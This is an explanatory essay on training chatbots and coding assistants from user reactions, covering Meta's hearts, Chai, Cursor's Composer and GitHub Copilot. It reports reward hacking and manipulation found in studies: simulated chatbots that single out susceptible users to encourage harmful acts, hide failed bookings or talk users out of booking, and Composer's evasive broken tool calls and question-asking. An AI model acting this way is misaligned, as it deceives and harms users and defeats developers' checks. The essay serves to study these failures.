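This can happen even if nobody likes the word itself. Suppose any reply to a thank-you gets a heart 0.3% of the time, whatever it says, and any other message gets one 0.1% of the time. If half of the messages containing "bye" are replies to a thank-you, then "bye" messages get hearts 0.2% of the time, about twice the usual rate. A reward model given the earlier conversation could in principle learn that farewells belong after a thank-you. But the older chatbot probably rarely said goodbye to someone who had just arrived, so the data would have contained few examples of that mistake getting no heart.

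The chatbot may repeat goodbyes because it copies its own earlier messages. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not raise the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier turns.

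The word "bye" explains little of the rise in hearts. The extra goodbyes make up about 2% of the aggressive version's messages, so even at twice the usual rate of hearts they would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Warmer wording and other closing remarks probably contributed more.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed, since Han and colleagues count hearts per message. If 1,000 conversations of ten messages each receive ten hearts in total, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot then asks fewer questions and the conversations shrink to eight messages, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.125%, which is a quarter higher even though users are no happier. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

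### What the 0.95 correlation shows

Meta also wanted to use P[Love] to screen new models before release. Han and colleagues tested it on ten earlier models, comparing each model's average P[Love] score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users got that model. The correlation was 0.95. Ten models is a small sample, but even the low end of a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 0.80, so P[Love] was clearly good at predicting hearts.

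Han and colleagues also conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for user satisfaction. This correlation can't establish that, because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts. If users gave hearts only for exclamation marks, a program that counted exclamation marks would also predict hearts well. The case for hearts as a measure of satisfaction rests on their link with retention, which is weak.

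Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they kept the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The rise in safety violations from 11.4% to nearly 13% suggests that the safety reward did not fully counteract it. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for tone and style, and advise against using it to approve a model without separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety.

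The A/B test has a statistical weakness as well. Meta assigned users to versions at random, but the significance test treats every prompt as independent. Twenty hearts from one enthusiastic user are weaker evidence than twenty hearts from twenty people. If each user sends *m* prompts, the usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between reactions by the same user. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for the moderate version. With ten prompts per user, a ρ of just 0.02 would push it above 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The 28% gain is much safer, since ρ would have to be almost 0.9. But the moderate version is the one that Han and colleagues thought struck a healthy balance, and the evidence that it earned more hearts at all is fragile.

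### Rewarding a heart only when the answer helps

Han and colleagues suggest fixing the goodbyes by counting P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they left this for later work. The model would still be rewarded for saying goodbye at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to "hello".

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, explain why a conditional reward can work better than changing the weights. When one goal is much easier than another, a model tends to pursue the easy one even if the developer gives the harder one more weight. Under a conditional reward, the easy goal earns no reward until the score for the harder one reaches a threshold. In tests on math problems, where they wanted answers that were both correct and short, conditional rewards improved the goal they prioritized more than a larger weight did.

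The table applies both methods to invented scores. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3, and in the last column hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.6.

| Situation and answer | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Added reward | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User says hello: offer of help | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| User says hello: fond goodbye | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
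| User states a false belief: plain correction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| User states a false belief: warm agreement | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The condition stops the goodbye from scoring highest but not the warm agreement, because the helpfulness model doesn't detect that the answer is false. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a program could check the math. Meta's helpfulness score predicts what annotators would prefer, so the condition is only as reliable as the annotators' judgment, which Han and colleagues wanted to move beyond. It would still improve on Meta's experiment, in which each reward had its own set of prompts, so an answer that training scored for hearts apparently got no helpfulness score.

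Another option is to predict many reactions instead of one. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. Their model predicts 39 kinds of user behavior, including complaints, insights and return visits. In simulated conversations, rewarding user agreement alone raised predicted retention by 95% as much as rewarding a balanced mix of 26 signals. But it also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in distress to users confiding less, not feeling better. If the developers had used a single reaction as the reward, they could easily have mistaken this for success.

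### Rewarding longer conversations

Two years before the Meta paper, the chatbot app Chai trained on nearly the opposite signal. Chai's users talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking, whether they would ask for a different reply, and how many stars they would give. For each message, the chatbot usually wrote four replies and showed the user the one with the highest score. This made conversations up to 70% longer without changing the chatbot's own weights.

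Chai's main method labeled the last reply or two in each conversation as failures, because the user had stopped talking. Meta's heart reactions cluster on those same replies. A farewell would therefore tend to score badly at Chai and well at Meta, whether or not the user had got what they came for.

Of Chai's signals, the request for a different reply is the closest to a complaint, and training on it worked surprisingly well. In a month-long test, a reward model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two raised retention by 30.3%. The margins of error are around 4.5 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but avoiding replies that users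 rejected seems to have retained more users than prolonging conversations did. Irvine and colleagues treated retention as the goal and did not test whether the extra conversation benefited users.

In a later Meta paper, Nie and colleagues were much more cautious about reactions. They developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and experimented with predicting hearts, thumbs and continued conversation. They concluded that such predictions are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model scores long answers above useful questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. And because reactions are more frequent in some kinds of conversation than in others, a reward model can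 predict them well by recognizing the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without evaluating the reply.

Nie and colleagues instead made the preferences of trained annotators their main reward, the reverse of what Han and colleagues had recommended. They used predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation only as extra scores when choosing example answers for the model to imitate.

Meta's twelfth version shows how a developer can notice that training has gone too far. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from users, but in only 43.7% on internal conversations. In the A/B test, engagement per active user was 2.9% lower. The team afterward treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two win rates, as a warning. This guards against a model that has learned the reward model's quirks, but not against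 flattery that users enjoy, because the final test was still engagement, which rose with seven of the eight versions Meta released after launch.

### Whether a warmer tone is harmless

Training on hearts may have affected more than the chatbot's tone and done more harm than a few misplaced goodbyes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that training a model to sound warmer can also make it wrong more often.

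They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the new replies. Before and after this training, each model answered questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

| Questions | Rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
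| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by 7.43 points on average, a large increase given that the original models' rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a much higher figure of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It narrowed to about 5 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

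Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). Any false facts it had added while making the replies warmer would probably have carried over into the cold ones, so they are unlikely to explain the result. The warm models' answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points.

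The experiment's instructions for warmth asked for replies like those of a user's closest and most supportive friend, and for validation of the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may start to validate beliefs too. Meta's chatbot instead learned its tone through reinforcement learning alongside a helpfulness reward, so the effect may not be the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect, and they suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement.

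Still, the study undermines the idea that a reward model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones is safe to use for style. Ordinary tests might not reveal the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except for one small model that dropped on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Han and colleagues list metrics for helpfulness, safety, refusals and hearts for their three versions, but none for factual accuracy. Hearts rose most in relationship support and companionship, where users are especially likely to be sad, and sadness widened the accuracy gap most in the warmth study.

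## An experiment with simulated users who reward bad advice

Meta could not tell from its count of users' hearts which users were rewarding bad answers. In a simulation, researchers can decide in advance which users will do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful advice, and observed what the chatbots learned.

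### Four settings and one training loop

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and wants permission to continue | Validation | To encourage the behavior, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the failure | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
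| Advice on risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Advice that led the user to try it, because the simulated user then had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A second copy of Llama usually played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view, though GPT-4o-mini did this for the risky acts. In each batch of 160 conversations, the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the ten with the highest ratings and a thumbs-down to the ten with the lowest. They trained the chatbot on these labels, had the new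 version hold fresh conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

A thumbs-up, like a heart, does not supply a preference pair. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It makes liked answers more likely than they were under a reference copy of the model, and disliked answers less likely. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain matters less to them. KTO borrows this idea by giving a liked answer the value

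σ(beta × (log(new probability / reference probability) − average drift))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. For a disliked answer, the two terms inside the inner brackets swap places. The curve flattens at both ends, so training gains little by pushing an answer further once its probability has already changed a great deal.

The chatbots began giving harmful answers within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded them. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan, advised her how to avoid notice and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

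### What the chatbot learned from 2% of users

Many people who confide in a therapist would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse, so Williams and colleagues created two kinds of user for the therapy setting. Susceptible users ("gameable" in the paper) gave high ratings to validation, while the others preferred compassionate advice that set limits. The chatbot could read notes about each user, much as a commercial chatbot can use its memory of earlier conversations. The notes contained nothing about ratings, but they implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

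Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating the other 98% much as it had before training. The susceptible users approved of validation and the majority disapproved of it, so the chatbot could win approval from both groups by treating them differently. A chatbot that learns which users want vegan recipes is also adapting to different users, but to serve a legitimate personal preference.

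Susceptible users got almost as much harmful advice when they made up 2% of the population as when they made up far more. In a blog post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of training examples from such users matters more than their share of the data. Similarly, a model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. If 2% of a product's 100 million users were susceptible, that would be two million people.

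### Why ratings and standard tests looked normal

Suppose the new chatbot gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with susceptible users and in none with other users, and approval among susceptible users rises from 50% to 90%. If susceptible users make up 2% of all users, average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. Harmful advice appears in 1.8% of all conversations. Someone who reads 100 of them at random has a 16% chance of finding no harmful advice, and may dismiss one or two cases as isolated mistakes.

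Standard tests can miss the problem because they contain no susceptible users. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues (2023) and a test for toxic language. One sycophancy test adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" to a quiz question and measures how accuracy changes. The other asks for comments on a poem, argument or solution that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on any of the tests. Scores changed little even for chatbots trained only on susceptible users, and the one that had learned to promote risky acts became less sycophantic by these measures.

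A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included a susceptible user's notes. One of the researchers expected much worse scores in that case, but the team had not yet tried it.

A reviewer who looked for stated bad intentions in the chatbot's reasoning would miss most cases of harmful advice. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with simulated users, 10% of whom were susceptible, and had it write out its reasons in a private scratchpad before it replied. Occasionally it wrote openly about exploiting a user's weakness, but it usually argued that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. In one case it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user painfully, but it still recommended the drug because "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

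### Why safety data and filtering fell short

The researchers first tried mixing examples of safe behavior into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, although they improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. This is probably because the safety examples did not involve the simulation's susceptible users, so the chatbot could learn to behave well on those examples and still encourage the pharmacist.

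Next they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and remove any in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering reduced harm in some settings, but no version was best everywhere, and the benefits of two versions did not add up when they were combined.

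In the booking setting, the filter missed some of the bad behavior. Its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter removed lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. Carroll gives an example in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment. When a user wants tickets to an international film festival, the chatbot warns that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. A user who takes this advice may never learn that the booking tool failed, whereas a user who is told that the booking succeeded will eventually find that there is no ticket.

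Filtering also failed in the therapy setting, for a different reason. The filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and nearly all of them by the end of training. The chatbot still became harmful because it was learning from borderline answers.

To see how this can happen, suppose answers are scored from 0, for firmly discouraging gambling, to 5, for urging the user to bet everything, and the filter removes everything above 2. Susceptible users still give a thumbs-up to answers at 2 and a thumbs-down to answers at 0, so training favors whatever distinguishes the two, such as more praise and fewer warnings. In the next round, some answers contain enough praise and few enough warnings to reach 3 or 4. The filter removes these from the training data but does not penalize them, and training on the remaining answers still moves the model in the same direction.

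Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if slightly more indulgent answers keep scoring higher. A stricter threshold also has limits, because the researchers already rejected anything above 2 on the five-point scale, which was roughly the level of harm in the therapy chatbot's answers before training.

### How much the simulation can show

The simulated users were language models playing characters whose preferences the researchers had written, and some details were plainly artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such behavior can emerge in plausible settings. They argue that the 2% result matters if a small minority of real users give misplaced approval, whether because they want validation, cannot see what the chatbot did, or vote before the harm appears. Repeating the experiment on vulnerable people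 would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

The reply is convincing that such users exist, since real people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also preferred a chatbot that endorsed their bad conduct. It is less convincing about how strongly such users would affect training, because the simulation had a rating for every conversation and used only the clearest successes and failures, while real users vote rarely and inconsistently.

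In a 2026 study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At that rate, ten million conversations would include about 33,000 such cases, though not all of these users would reward bad advice. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose among them. Its choices had little effect on how often Claude took over the user's judgment. The reward model was less biased than raw thumbs-up votes, but it offered little protection.

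The notes about gullible users were also an unusually strong clue. Williams and colleagues tried other clues in populations where half the users were susceptible:

| How the two kinds of user differed | Result |
|---|---|
| An obvious difference in the first message, with no notes | The chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster than with the notes |
| A subtle difference in the first message, with no notes | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two turns |
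| No difference at the start | It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of the others |
| Favorite color, red or blue | It learned faster than with the notes about gullibility |

The result for color means that the chatbot doesn't need to understand vulnerability, because any trait that predicts approval is enough. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

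But a weak clue is far more useful when half the users are susceptible than when 2% are. If 20 of 1,000 users were susceptible, the rates for identical openings would mean harmful advice for 15 of those 20 and 196 of the other 980. If validation gains as much approval from a susceptible user as it loses from anyone else, it increases expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. When 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must therefore be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes easily met that standard, but a slightly needy tone might not. The 2% result is therefore most relevant to chatbots that remember a lot about their users.

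### What later experiments found

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when the chatbot isn't told which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted validation from 0 to 50%. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault and half not.

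The chatbot became more likely to endorse everyone. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, its endorsement of posters at fault rose by three to four points. With no validation-seekers, its endorsement rate did not change. Endorsement rose almost as much for posters at fault who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

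Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had become worse at telling who was at fault. The standard measure is

*d′* = *z*(share of posters not at fault whom it endorses) − *z*(share of posters at fault whom it endorses)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The original model endorsed 61% and 34%, so *d′* was about 0.7. It would also be about 0.7 if those figures rose to 75% and 49%. This is roughly what happened in training, where the bar for endorsement fell but *d′* did not. Teaching the model to judge fault better would thus miss the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users or adding some who reward being challenged.

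When users' wishes were visible during training, the same method taught the chatbot to target posters who wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. This fits the earlier result that a model targets users it can identify and becomes more indulgent with everyone if it can't identify them. Both results come from small models and simulated users.

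Other work suggests that the effect varies with the model and the setting. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a simulated population with 10% biased users modestly raised a model's deception rate under KTO, from 27.9% to 31.1%. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three of the original settings, with half the users susceptible. They measured how much more harmful each model was to susceptible users than to others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in therapy talk (rank correlation −0.84) but grow for risky acts (0.81) and politics (0.72).

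Eshuijs and colleagues changed the risky-acts setting step by step and traced the reversal to two features. Larger models became more cautious when the chatbot was cast as a therapist, but they were also better than smaller models at exploiting the hint in a validation-seeking writing style. Safety training also mattered, since two mid-sized models without it became very harmful in therapy conversations.

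The training method may explain some of the difference from the original experiment. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, so a model could learn a harmful answer only if it was one of those five. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gave rare harmful answers a better chance of entering the training data. None of the 11 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the original study had 27 billion, so neither study shows what would happen with today's much larger models.

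### Testing an update on the users it learned from

A developer can check for targeting by testing the new model on its training prompts, including any notes about the user. Williams and colleagues found that an LLM judge could recognize overt harm in therapy conversations and political answers this way, but often missed subtler steering in the other two settings. Outside testers usually can't run this check because they don't have the prompts.

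Williams and Carroll later worked on a related method at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An LLM judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behavior. The unreleased model therefore received earlier messages that might reveal a susceptible user, which a standard test would leave out.

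The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a behavior later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same kinds of behavior. The method's worst estimate was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the test environment did not match the real one. The method can also miss rare failures, since a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain something that happens once in ten million.

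For rare failures, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which tests more of the risky conversations and then adjusts the overall failure rate to account for this. If 2% of users are susceptible, 1,000 random conversations include only about 20 with them. A developer could instead test 500 conversations with susceptible users and 500 with everyone else, then calculate the overall failure rate as 0.02 × the first group's rate + 0.98 × the second's. If the model failed in 90% of the first group's conversations and none of the second's, the overall rate would still be only 1.8%, but the developer would also see the 90% rate among susceptible users.

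It is hard to know which groups of users to compare, because the model may have learned to use a trait as arbitrary as a favorite color. One option is to find users who vote for answers that an independent judge considers harmful, then look for what those users have in common. After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify susceptible users so that the developer could exclude them from training. Carroll thought the trained chatbot might already have learned which traits mattered, but he had no tested method. Excluding these users would also discard their corrective feedback. For example, a user who wants an excuse to gamble may also correctly report that the chatbot booked the wrong flight.

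## How Cursor trains a coding assistant on what users do with its edits

Programmers are more likely than most chatbot users to find out that an answer was wrong, because they can run the code. They also have a reason to care, since a faulty edit becomes part of a program they have to keep working. Training on what programmers do with an assistant's edits should therefore capture more corrective feedback than training on heart reactions.

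Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, has trained its own model, Composer, on what users do with its edits. Composer reads a user's files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method and two ways it went wrong. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and tbreak reports that the deal closed on August 14, 2026. By the end of November, SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

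### Five hours from one version to the next

Developers mostly train coding models in simulations, where the model works on a copy of a project and a program scores the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it, so they added training on real sessions. Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
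2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version on fixed tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. This speed keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the model being trained or a nearly identical one.

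Suppose an old version deleted failing tests in 10% of its edits, users objected, and one update cut the rate to 1%. If Cursor kept training on the old sessions, they would still contain as many objections as before. Training would keep discouraging a habit the model had almost lost, perhaps until the model would not delete even an obsolete test. The old sessions would also contain no objections to any new mistakes the update introduced. Jackson and colleagues warn more generally that older data makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. They say that even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and needs large batches.

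In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. All three are improvements, but the post doesn't give the starting rates, the margins of error or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. Faster replies may also explain some of the drop in complaints by putting users in a better mood. Kept edits are a better training target than thumbs-up ratings, but if persistence and complaints were part of the reward, as seems likely, the A/B test partly measured what training had already optimized, as OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update did.

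### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer has to write a tool call in a particular format to edit a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for those examples. As a result, it learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The original rule seems reasonable because an invalid call is little evidence of whether the model can program, but it gave Composer a way to avoid being penalized for failure.

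An example with invented numbers shows why this raised Composer's score. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and users keep 90% of Composer's edits on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones.

| Composer's response | Average score, easy task | Average score, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the edit | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Broken tool call, examples discarded | 0 | 0 |
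| Broken tool call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 |

Discarding an example doesn't by itself make broken calls more likely. But training lowers the probability of honest attempts on hard tasks, because most of them fail. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%, so broken calls gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. The company doesn't say in its post how it noticed the problem.

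In the table, a clarifying question is still the best response to a hard task after that fix. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. With the table's invented scores, asking questions would stop being the better choice once only easy tasks remained. In Cursor's actual reward function, a quirk that the post doesn't explain kept the incentive from ever reversing, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention.

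This failure can look like progress to a developer who tracks only the share of edits that users keep. For example, if Composer attempts 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, users might keep 76 of the 100 edits. If it asks a question on every hard task instead, they might keep 72 of 80. The share rises from 76% to 90%, but users get less done.

Cursor noticed because it was also monitoring how often Composer made edits, and then changed the reward function to stabilize that rate. It could not simply penalize questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Meta had the opposite problem with thumbs-up votes, which users tended to give to a final answer rather than to the useful question before it.

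### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including any weakness in how Cursor collects feedback and turns it into a reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas users with work to do are less forgiving, and each attempt to cheat becomes in effect a bug report.

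Training on real user sessions has some advantages. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward. Real sessions don't give the model that cue. Many coding errors, such as a program that won't start, are also easy for users to notice. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so complaints about such errors can inform the next update or the one after.

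But the two cases in the post are poor evidence for the claim. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance could not affect training while Cursor was discarding those examples. Staff found the excess of questions through monitoring, not through the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward gives a better model by definition "if our reward truly captures what users want", and neither case met that condition.

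Users also sometimes keep a flawed edit because fixing it is more trouble than living with it. Suppose an edit increases a page's load time from one second to three. The user notices, but a rewrite would take an afternoon, so they keep the edit and the log records a success, just as it would if they had never noticed.

Developers also make mistakes when they review code carefully. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), three developers compared pieces of code for each task, and their majority vote identified the correct code 84.9% of the time and the more efficient code 74.9% of the time. They spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task, and none reported low confidence. Someone approving dozens of edits a day is unlikely to spend that long on each one.

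### What acceptance measures at GitHub Copilot

Whether the user accepts a suggestion is the quickest signal a coding assistant gets, but also the weakest, because the user has rarely run the code yet. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, found that acceptance correlated with how productive users felt more strongly than any other measure of use did, including how much accepted code stayed unchanged. The correlation was only 0.24, though, and users may misjudge their own productivity.

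In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers finished tasks faster with the larger of two CodeLlama models, but they accepted only 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% for the smaller model (a gap that could be chance) and 15% for GPT-3.5. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting more. A change in who uses the product could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

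One remedy is to check what the user does after accepting a suggestion. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) counts a suggestion as strongly accepted only if the user then changes less than half of it, and 49.1% of suggestions met that standard. GitHub Copilot now counts the accepted characters that users have not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. This catches suggestions that users accept by reflex and then delete, but five minutes is rarely long enough to test a program thoroughly.

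*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a more cautious use of these signals than Cursor's. An LLM judge and a set of programmed checks, rather than users' responses, directly set the reward for the new model, and each answer either passes or fails. Over 24 rounds, the teams compared the judge's verdicts with records of suggestions that users had accepted or rejected, and had an AI agent revise the judge's instructions to reduce the disagreements. Users' behavior therefore shapes the standard, but a single careless acceptance doesn't reward a bad edit. However, the model can now exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the users'.

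The teams also saw reward hacking when they tried a bonus for responses containing several edits, because models learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. The nine candidate models trained with the bonus had a median acceptance rate of 30.7% in an offline test that predicts users' reactions, compared with 34.4% for nine trained without it. The teams dropped the bonus, though it may not explain the whole gap because the groups differed in other ways.

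The Copilot experiments also tested the claim about unforgiving users. In the second round, two candidate models met all the numerical criteria, including those based on real users' behavior in an A/B test. Staff then tried the models and found that they made suggestions too often, put insertions in the wrong place and duplicated code. The teams turned such failures into a short set of test cases, which they ran on later versions before any A/B test. Users had presumably seen the same faults, but their reactions were too scattered or too mild to show up in the averages.

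Even a clear reaction may have nothing to do with the code. The editor sometimes showed an ignored suggestion a second time in a different form. When the teams stopped this without changing the model, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, while accepted suggestions and retained characters did not change significantly. Compared with the old system, the new model alone raised dismissals by 12.24%. Combined with this fix and three other changes to the editor, the new model lowered them by 10.06%, though that reduction is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures tested. A developer who used dismissals as a reward signal would have penalized the model for problems caused by the editor.

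### Faults that appear after the update

Some defects take weeks to surface. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to open-source projects. When someone later changed a line, the median delay was about 40 days. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release about 190 versions in that time. If it waited for such evidence, it would be training on data from a model many versions out of date, so the frequent updates that keep its data on-policy also exclude the slowest corrections.

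A later change to the code may not be a correction either. Rahman and colleagues classed 35.6% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified agents' code as bug fixes. Most of the rest added features, adapted the code to new conditions or had no clear purpose. Rewarding the model when its code stays unchanged would therefore penalize good code that was replaced only because the project's needs changed.

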